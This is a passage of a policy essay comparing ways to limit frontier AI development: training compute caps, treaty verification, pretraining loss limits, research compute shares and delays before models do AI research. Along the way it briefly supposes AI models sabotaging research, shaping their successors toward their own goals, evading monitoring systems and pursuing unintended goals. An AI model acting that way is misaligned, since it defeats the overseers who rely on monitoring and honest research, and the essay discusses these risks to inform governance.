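OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, had a rule that sounded clear but depended on OpenAI's own risk scores. The company would release only models that it scored "medium" or below after safeguards.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind later made their commitments depend on what other companies did. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it followed its own framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce any such change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force in early December 2026, has an appendix on commitments related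 to competitors.

Such conditions are reasonable for a company that fears falling behind a less careful rival. But if each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, one careless release could free all of them from their promises. In the earlier model of a deal without a court, such a release would count as an alarm, and a vague test for comparable safeguards would produce many false alarms. This is one reason for the 2026 proposals that the companies accept joint limits.

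A company can slow down without an agreement. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Since April, Anthropic's policy had explicitly allowed the company to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. But a company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

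## Would a cap on training compute work as a bright line for AI?

A joint limit would have to cover something that rivals can check without trusting each other's judgement. Researchers have worked out one candidate, a cap on training compute, in particular detail. The parties would agree that nobody may train a model with more than a fixed number of operations (FLOP), however safe its developer believes it to be.

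### Counting the operations in advance

A company chooses the size of a model and the amount of training data before it starts, so anyone who knows both can estimate the total. For a standard language model,

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from, usually a little shorter than a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 40 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about

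6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

Under a cap of 10^24, the company would have to cut the text to about 4.2 trillion tokens or the model to about 11 billion parameters.

The European Commission (2025) describes a second method, which estimates compute from the hardware. If the company uses 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, and each runs at half its top speed, or about 10^15 operations a second, the run takes about four days. If a company declares a small model but keeps that many chips busy for a month, the two estimates won't match.

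Compute has other advantages as a target. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes it as detectable, quantifiable, excludable and concentrated. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and very few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Training data and algorithms have no such bottleneck, since anyone who has them can copy them.

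### A ban at 10^24

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published a complete draft treaty built around compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could prove in advance that a training run would produce such a system, so the draft tells the parties to assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits has that aim. The limits themselves are numbers:

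| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Training run above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |
| Chips together equal to more than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

The chip limit helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own more. At half speed, those chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster just below the chip limit would therefore take a long time to break the ban.

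The separate limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and published many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall those copies, but it can prohibit people from making them much more capable.

Scher and colleagues write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reject capability tests as the trigger because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. They would still use tests to help decide when to move a compute cap.

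Testing a model after training may also be too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Its developer could delete the model but could hardly prove to a rival that no copies remained. A cap on training, like a ban on producing plutonium, applies at the stage where the equipment is hardest to hide.

The 10^24 ban is a bright line, but it serves as a backstop to a licensing system that depends on inspectors' judgement. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over its code and data for inspection and use only techniques on an approved list. Either country's inspectors can refuse permission.

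Even the ban needs conventions for counting. Chips can do more operations per second at lower precision, so the draft specifies how to count operations. Its limits apply to each training run, so the parties would also have to agree on when one run ends and another begins. Inspectors could deal with many such disputes by refusing to approve a suspicious series of runs, provided each run was large enough to need approval.

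### A thousandfold disagreement

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four of the eight specify a total above which training would be illegal:

| Proposal | Banned above | Approval or licence needed above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given |
| *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others | 10^27 | 10^25 |
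| *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 |

All the limits are powers of ten, and round numbers like these help a cap hold once the parties have agreed on it. But the highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest, and no visible change in what models can do shows where between them the cap should go. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large a training run must be to become dangerous. They chose a low number because they think a cap that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. Their limit would forbid new runs as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations and was close to the most advanced in August 2025.

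A lower cap is also harder to check. The next table shows how long a secret cluster would need to break each cap, assuming that every chip runs at half its top speed:

| Hidden H100s | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find a site with about 10,000 H100s if nobody has tried to disguise it, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hotel or a hospital. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. They think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if a government is hiding it.

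A site that satellites could easily miss might therefore break the strictest cap in under two weeks but would need decades to break the loosest. The strict cap leaves a wider margin of safety, but rivals can rely on it only if they account for nearly all the chips. Tracking new chips from the factory looks feasible while so few companies make them, but finding the old ones is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that would still leave about a million untraced.

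### What did the chips do?

Finding a data centre doesn't show what its owner uses it for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how inspectors might establish this for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Each party would first declare its large clusters and what it does with them. Inspectors would then check that

- the declared work took place as described,
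- that work followed the rules,
- the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and
- there were no large undeclared clusters.

A careful cheater will try to evade the weakest check. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a breach of any of the first three conditions but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden cluster, their chance of catching such a cheater is about 40%.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The technical methods could use sealed computers that examine a company's model and report only whether it passed, which would make it easier to check compliance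 while protecting secrets.

The third check relies on what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors estimate the total work a cluster did, subtract the declared jobs, and look for a gap. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at half speed does about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. A secret run of 10^24 operations would be only 1.3% of that. In a cluster of 100,000 chips it would be 0.13%, which would be hard to detect with power meters. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small jobs could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. They were writing about projects far larger than the smallest that the draft treaty bans, so their conclusions support a cap of 10^27 better than one of 10^24.

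They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI using several independent layers of evidence. But people could probably get around the technical layers until researchers do much more work on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

Baker and colleagues also separate the problem of verifying compliance from the question of whether the rule is any good. Inspectors might prove that a company trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, and the model might still be dangerous. If rule-makers can't target the danger precisely, Baker and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds that governments review periodically. They doubt that any fixed compute limit can hold back dangerous abilities permanently, and see verification mainly as a way to understand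 new abilities and prepare defences before they spread. This aim is more modest than the long halt that Scher and colleagues want.

### Better algorithms

A company that obeys the cap can still make better models. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on compute would not by itself pause AI development, even if it were lower than what companies commonly use, because training data and algorithms would keep improving.

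Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could match today's runs of 2.7 × 10^25 after three years and of 10^27 after a little over six. Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. At 60, a run of 10^24 could match today's 10^27 in about 20 months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

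The parties could keep lowering the cap, but that raises problems about who decides and how often. They would also have to lower the chip limit. If 16 H100s is the right limit now and algorithms improve threefold a year, the right limit in three years will be less than one chip. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

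Their draft therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable or that helps people evade verification. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so interviews and whistleblowers might reveal a secret programme. But a ban on research aimed at superintelligence is much less clear than a limit of 10^24. Officials would have to decide which experiments count, and could easily disagree about work that makes models both cheaper and safer. Barnett warns that watching researchers would achieve far less if AI systems did the research themselves. This may happen soon, since Anthropic has said it met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress.

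Compute limits are most robust over a few years. For a longer halt, the bright line depends on a vague one beside it.

### Training spread over many sites

A company or government could also make a breach harder to find by dividing a training run among many smaller data centres, though the run would still be illegal because the cap applies to its total compute. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a run that splits 100,000 H100s evenly among 20 sites. Even if splitting the run this way cost 30% more, they think a government could easily afford it.

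Chips usually have to exchange a great deal of data during training. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* examines a proposal to use this as a safeguard. If inspectors limited the speed of the connections between chips, the chips could still run existing models but would struggle to train large new ones. The main threat to the proposal is better methods of distributed training. Kryś and colleagues report that some already cut the traffic between chips a thousandfold or more.

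Private groups pose less of a threat than governments. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training over the internet is technically feasible at the largest scale and is growing about twentyfold a year, but says the groups doing it are unlikely to gather as much compute as the leading companies this decade. A government that already owns many data centres wouldn't face that shortage.

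MIRI has responded with a more detailed chip limit, which now covers clusters with a large amount of memory as well as those with a lot of processing power, according to its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. Like the 1930 limit on total cruiser tonnage, the addition extends the rule to a substitute, and inspectors can still check it by looking at the equipment.

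### Computation after training

Developers can also shift some computation from training to use, which a training cap doesn't cover. A model often gives better answers if it works on a problem for longer or tries it many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that does much more computation for each answer. A developer could then stay within the strictest cap. Ansari found that none of the EU's threshold, a similar US threshold that the government has since revoked, and the UK's emerging code of practice counts computation during use.

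One remedy is to count the compute used to run a model as well as the compute used to train it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the logarithms of the two, with a weight for each. If both weights are 1, a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10^16 on an answer scores 24 + 16 = 40, the same as a model trained with 10^26 that uses 10^14. This measure probably fits capability better, but whoever runs the model can change the compute used per answer at any time. Inspectors therefore could not determine before training whether the model would comply, and being able to do so was one of the main attractions of a compute cap.

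Barnett also replies that a model that becomes dangerous only when it does an enormous amount of computation may need a large cluster that inspectors already monitor. Monitoring these clusters would help against a few very demanding uses, but less if a modest amount of extra computation were enough to make a model dangerous. Monitoring how people use models also works best when the company running them cooperates. Ansari assessed 20 methods of monitoring use and judged that the technology for 15 was already in commercial use, but that none was adequate against a capable state running the models itself.

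Small amounts of further training can matter too. Ansari's earlier *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, 1% is 10^23, the draft treaty's limit on further training. The treaty would therefore prevent a major overhaul of such a model but permit most ordinary adaptation, including some that could make it more dangerous.

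### Large runs that threaten nobody

A compute cap would also restrict some harmless projects. A company might need a very large run to train a system that drives cars or forecasts the weather. The cap wouldn't affect physics simulations or computer graphics, which don't involve training, but inspectors would have to tell the difference. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 papers describes work by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari on distinguishing training from other uses by observing how the chips behave.

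The draft treaty lets its technical body exempt safe activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP, unless a country on its governing council objects. Each exemption matches the rule more closely to the risk but also makes violations easier to disguise, as the INF Treaty's exemption for fixed launchers did. An exemption for self-driving cars would be easier to police than the one for launchers because inspectors can look at the training data. A system trained only on video from roads is unlikely to become a superintelligence, whatever its owner intends.

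If a dangerous run could cause a catastrophe, the earlier example of 100 training runs suggests that the parties should grant few exemptions and accept the resulting losses. But those losses fall on particular companies and countries, which may refuse to sign or press for their own exemptions.

### The same numbers used as triggers

Governments have already put compute thresholds into law, but they use them to impose duties rather than to ban anything. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold if other facts point to a high risk, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines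 on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains.

The EU uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help identify general-purpose models, which carry lighter duties. It covers only models that generate things like text, speech or images. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that specialised systems above the threshold, such as weather forecasters, don't count as general-purpose if they lack general abilities.

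California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the line at 10^26 operations. In California, most duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing serious risks and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed the final changes to the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act requires developers to publish a report when they release a model above the line. The changes also tied its heavier duties to a developer's revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

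The same general-purpose language model would face very different treatment depending on its size:

| Training compute | Draft treaty | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 | Needs inspectors' approval | General-purpose model | Below the line |
| 5 × 10^24 | Banned | General-purpose model | Below the line |
| 5 × 10^25 | Banned | Presumed systemic risk | Below the line |
| 5 × 10^26 | Banned | Presumed systemic risk | Duties apply |

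A badly placed line does less damage if crossing it only triggers duties. In the example of 100 runs, the cap stopped 20 harmless runs, for a loss of 40. If the law instead required a report, at a loss of 0.1 per run, the total loss for those 20 runs would be only 2. Companies would also have less to gain from hiding a run, so the law could work with lighter inspection.

But the duties don't stop the dangerous runs. In that example, the cap stopped eight of them, preventing an expected loss of 400. The reports and safeguards would have to prevent about 90% of that loss to do as much good overall as the cap. They might come close if the law required strong safeguards and someone checked them. A duty to publish a framework is weaker, because the company still decides most of what the framework requires. California's compute line determines which developers must write a framework, but outsiders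 still have to judge whether each framework is strict enough, as they have had to with Anthropic's.

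## What should AI companies measure if they agree to slow down?

California's compute threshold doesn't limit how fast companies improve their models. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for limiting that speed. By December, researchers and two of the largest companies were arguing in public about what such a limit should measure.

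### Four options, from easy to ideal

In August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published four options for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked them out in about a week and call them tentative.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on making the most advanced models more capable, including models a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for customers. Lifland and colleagues see a pause as a stopgap until rules that would let training resume are ready.

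Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so Lifland and colleagues would require the company to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, which is easier to check. The company would then have little reason to use that share to develop a valuable technique, because its rivals could copy it.

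The third option is to let a company use a model for AI research only after a set period, perhaps nine months, has passed since the model finished training. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build a better one. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit its own goals.

The last option is a ceiling on risk itself. Independent assessors would examine each company, and the government might require it to keep the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that kills or permanently disempowers humanity, below 1% a month. Lifland and colleagues call this their best guess at the ideal regime, because the other three options regulate only proxies for risk. Under a risk ceiling, a company could get permission to continue by switching to less efficient but safer methods or by presenting a strong safety case, whereas a pause would stop it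 even if it did either.

They also say that a risk ceiling would need more preparation and might be hard to carry out competently. Risk assessment is subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse this option more easily than the others. Nobody could check the estimates against results, even though a 1% ceiling looks like a bright line. If the assessors put the risk at 1% a month when it was really 3%, there would still be a 69% chance of a year without a catastrophe, and their estimates would then look sound. With German banks, researchers could compare the risk estimates with what thousands of borrowers had done, defaulted or repaid, and so show that the banks had understated their risks.

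Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with the simplest option, even though they prefer another rule, and work towards the harder ones. Along the way, they would choose either compute shares or the research delay.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should instead compare their models by pretraining loss and use that measure in shared safety standards.

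To calculate the loss, a company runs the model on text that was not in its training data, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. If the model gave the correct token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −ln p. The model's score is the average loss over many tokens, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce major new results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be.

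He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. Companies would promise not to exceed a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition is a successor to today's main monitoring method, which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

A loss limit has one clear advantage over a cap on total training compute, because it accounts for better algorithms. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, its compute figure falls but its loss doesn't change. This already matters. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them were among the most advanced models in the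 world, yet they fell below the compute line in California's and New York's laws.

The loss is also falling quickly. In an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's measurements of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so negotiators could easily spend longer agreeing on a limit than a company needs to reach it.

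The new rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, much of the acceleration was catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text was small.

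Pachocki's proposal also needs a second line that sets when companies may cross the first. He asks for a "concrete milestone" but leaves the industry to choose it. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on LessWrong, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Even if the limit on loss is a clear number, the decision to lift it could depend on the same kind of judgement as a safety case.

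### The same text with two different scores

Companies can't yet compare their losses directly. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its average loss per token.

Suppose two companies' models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.92. If the other divides it into 160, its average is 0.75. Under a rule that companies must stop once their average falls below 0.8, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue, even though both models have a loss of 1.2 per word.

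Counting per word or per character fixes this part of the problem, and Manheim reports that OpenAI staff quickly said the adjustment wasn't hard. The companies would also have to use the same text, since each now tests its models on its own data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Manheim still questions OpenAI's good faith, because it proposed a common measure that happened to favour itself and left its rivals to explain why the measure needed adjusting.

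### What pretraining loss leaves out

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three reasons why loss would make a poor limit.

One problem with using loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

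| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain about 16.6 points a year on its version of the index, so 22 points is roughly 16 months of progress. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

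The same thing happened over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone watching only the loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already explained that regulators like to focus on pretraining because it needs scarce resources that they can track and its results are roughly predictable. Those advantages matter less if progress comes from somewhere else.

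A study of models that anyone can download gives a better idea of how much a loss limit would miss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how the capability scores of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 depended on their loss and release date. The best open models improved by about 13.3 points a year. At a fixed loss, models improved by 6.9 points a year, or 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%).

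If the same were true of the leading companies, a gain of 20 points would take about 18 months without a limit and 35 months with one. But companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put more effort into later training. If this made progress at a fixed loss 50% faster, the 20 points would take only 23 months, and the limit would delay them by five months instead of 17. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies, especially once a limit has changed what they work on.

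Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looked worse but its abilities stayed the same. The Chinese news site Phoenix Tech (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks this would cost them almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, so its average loss is infinite too, even though it could still be extremely capable.

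An auditor would notice a missing Z, but would need to read the company's training code and data to find subtler gaming. Even then, a company might have a legitimate reason to change how it divides up text or what it trains the model to predict. Larsen and colleagues admit that it could be unclear what counts as gaming. Checking that a company hasn't gamed even a single published number therefore requires a good deal of access.

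The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The multitask model predicts this kind of shift when an agreement covers only one of two activities. Kaplan thinks more reinforcement learning could make models more likely to pursue goals their developers didn't intend. According to Phoenix Tech, Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This evidence shows that reinforcement learning can go wrong, but not that it is always more dangerous than better pretraining. A company can also repair a flawed environment.

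Kaplan would still publish the loss, along with a capability score for the finished model, a test of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside each company would check the results, including those for models that outsiders can't use. These added measures track the danger more closely than the loss does, but they are harder to turn into a limit. Anthropic found with its own policy that people can disagree about whether a model has doubled the pace of research even when they have the same evidence.

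### Is a flawed limit better than none?

Larsen and colleagues had made several of the same criticisms two days before Kaplan's reply but still supported the loss limit. They think it would slow development and be harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case. The companies could amend the measure when they found problems and later add limits on other kinds of training. On this view, an incomplete limit does harm only if it replaces a better one.

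Kaplan's third objection is harder to answer in this way. If companies replace each unit of blocked pretraining with half a unit of extra reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning is twice as dangerous per unit, the limit doesn't reduce the danger even if everyone obeys it. Nobody knows the real figures. Larsen and colleagues also think that existing pretrained models may be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then find ways to advance AI despite the limit.

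They worry more about what happens when the limit ends. Companies could keep discovering better algorithms without using them in a large training run. If a limit lasts a year and a company then makes up that year's progress in three months, it ends up only three months later than it would have been without the limit. The public gains those three months but has to cope with a year's progress in a quarter of the time. A spy or a departing employee could also take the unused algorithms to a company that has not agreed to the limit.

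Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is still worth having unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. Companies could also lift the limit gradually. But Larsen and colleagues would much prefer a version that also restricts research on algorithms, which is one reason the AI Futures Project favours limits on computing power used for research.

### A 15% cap on research

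In November, two of its members, Larsen and Dean (2026), developed the idea of compute shares into a more detailed proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In their example of an AI company today, that share is 66%. The company would move computing power above the cap to serving customers, safety research and checks for misuse.

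They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI rapidly improves AI) by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

The cap covers experiments as well as final training runs, so it would also slow reinforcement learning and the discovery of new algorithms. This avoids the main gap in a loss limit. Companies could still switch their chips back to research when the cap ended, but they would have fewer unused discoveries to exploit.

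To show that it was complying, a company would first record every job its chips ran and how long each one took. It would convert the hours on different kinds of chip into one unit, and use AI and human reviewers to separate the jobs that could make models more capable from the rest. It would then publish each group's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

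Each report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of the computing power in that category had really gone into making models more capable, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time, compared with about 45% if only a fiftieth had. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project had been misclassified.

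The weak part of the rule is the word "capabilities". Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit they can't define the word crisply. The 15% is a bright line, but deciding which work counts towards it requires judgement, sometimes about thousands of jobs. The August plan to publish all safety research would require fewer of these decisions, but it would also reveal more to rivals.

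On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) say that the basic procedure would not be robust enough if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. A company might deliberately misreport its work, or its staff might gradually come to describe more of it as something else. They argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If they mean 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. That would be 40% over the cap, but still less than a third of the original 66%. With an error that size, auditors could still tell whether a company had made a deep cut, but they might not be able to tell whether it had cut from 66% to 60%.

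The cap also limits the share of a company's computing power rather than the absolute amount. If the company's total computing power doubled every year, 15% of it would match the amount in the original 66% after a little over two years.

Larsen and Dean think companies should publish audited figures even if nobody agrees to a cap. Almost any other limit would need these figures, because without them a company could obey the limit on most of its chips and break it on the rest.

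### Making AI research wait

A delay before new models may do research looks easier to define, because it depends on a date. Anthropic's version, proposed by Amodei, would last perhaps 60 to 90 days. The company is trying out a 14-day delay on its own, which is much shorter than the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested.

The length of the wait matters more than the clarity of the date. If the best models gain 16.6 points a year on the capability index, a 14-day wait leaves researchers with a model about 0.6 points behind the newest one. A wait of 60 to 90 days leaves them 3 to 4 points behind, and a nine-month wait leaves them 12 points behind. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 was 22 points. Progress may now be faster than that trend, in which case the same wait would leave researchers further behind.

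The rule also depends on what counts as a new model. A company that improves its models a little every week would need to know whether each update restarts the clock. Since the newest model would already exist, auditors would need detailed records of how the company's staff used it.

Anthropic has also shown that a clear delay can do little if it applies to the wrong activity. In late November, Amodei announced that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before pretraining its next model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

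That is around 6% of the delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the six weeks, so the company could start the training run later but with better methods. Its rivals didn't have to delay anything. Amodei said the purpose was to improve security and alignment, and six weeks may have helped with that. But anyone judging the commitment by how easy it was to state, or by whether Anthropic kept it, would greatly overestimate how much it delayed the danger.

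The estimates of 2 to 3 days for this delay and a year for the 15% cap come from the same organisation, which favours limits on research compute. Neither is precise, but rounding alone can't explain the difference. While it lasts, the cap restricts most of the work that improves models, whereas the delay moved the start of one run.

A cap on research compute looks like the best of the limits proposed so far to try first. It is less tidy than a loss limit, but it covers more of the ways companies make progress, and a large cut would still have an effect if the audit was somewhat wrong. Pretraining loss and capability scores would also be useful, because they would show whether progress had slowed. In the table, fit means how closely the measure follows the danger, and intrusiveness means how much outsiders would have to see. The ratings are rough judgements.

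| Measure | Clarity | Fit | Ease of gaming | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on improving models | High | Low: stops safe and dangerous work alike | Low, if auditors can account for the chips | Medium |
| Limit on pretraining loss | High, once companies share a test | Low to medium: misses later training | High | Low for the number, high for checking it |
| Cap on research compute | Medium: clear share, blurred categories | Medium: slows most kinds of progress | Medium | High |
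| Delay before models do research | High, except for frequent updates | Medium: depends on the length | Medium | High |
| Capability score after training | Medium | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | Low | High, if the assessors are right | High, if companies can sway the assessors | Very high |

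## Can a simple line be kept up to date?

Limits on AI research and training would weaken as companies bought more chips and found better algorithms. The agreement can include ways to change the limits, but each one makes the limits less clear or gives someone a chance to weaken them.

### A ban with lists attached

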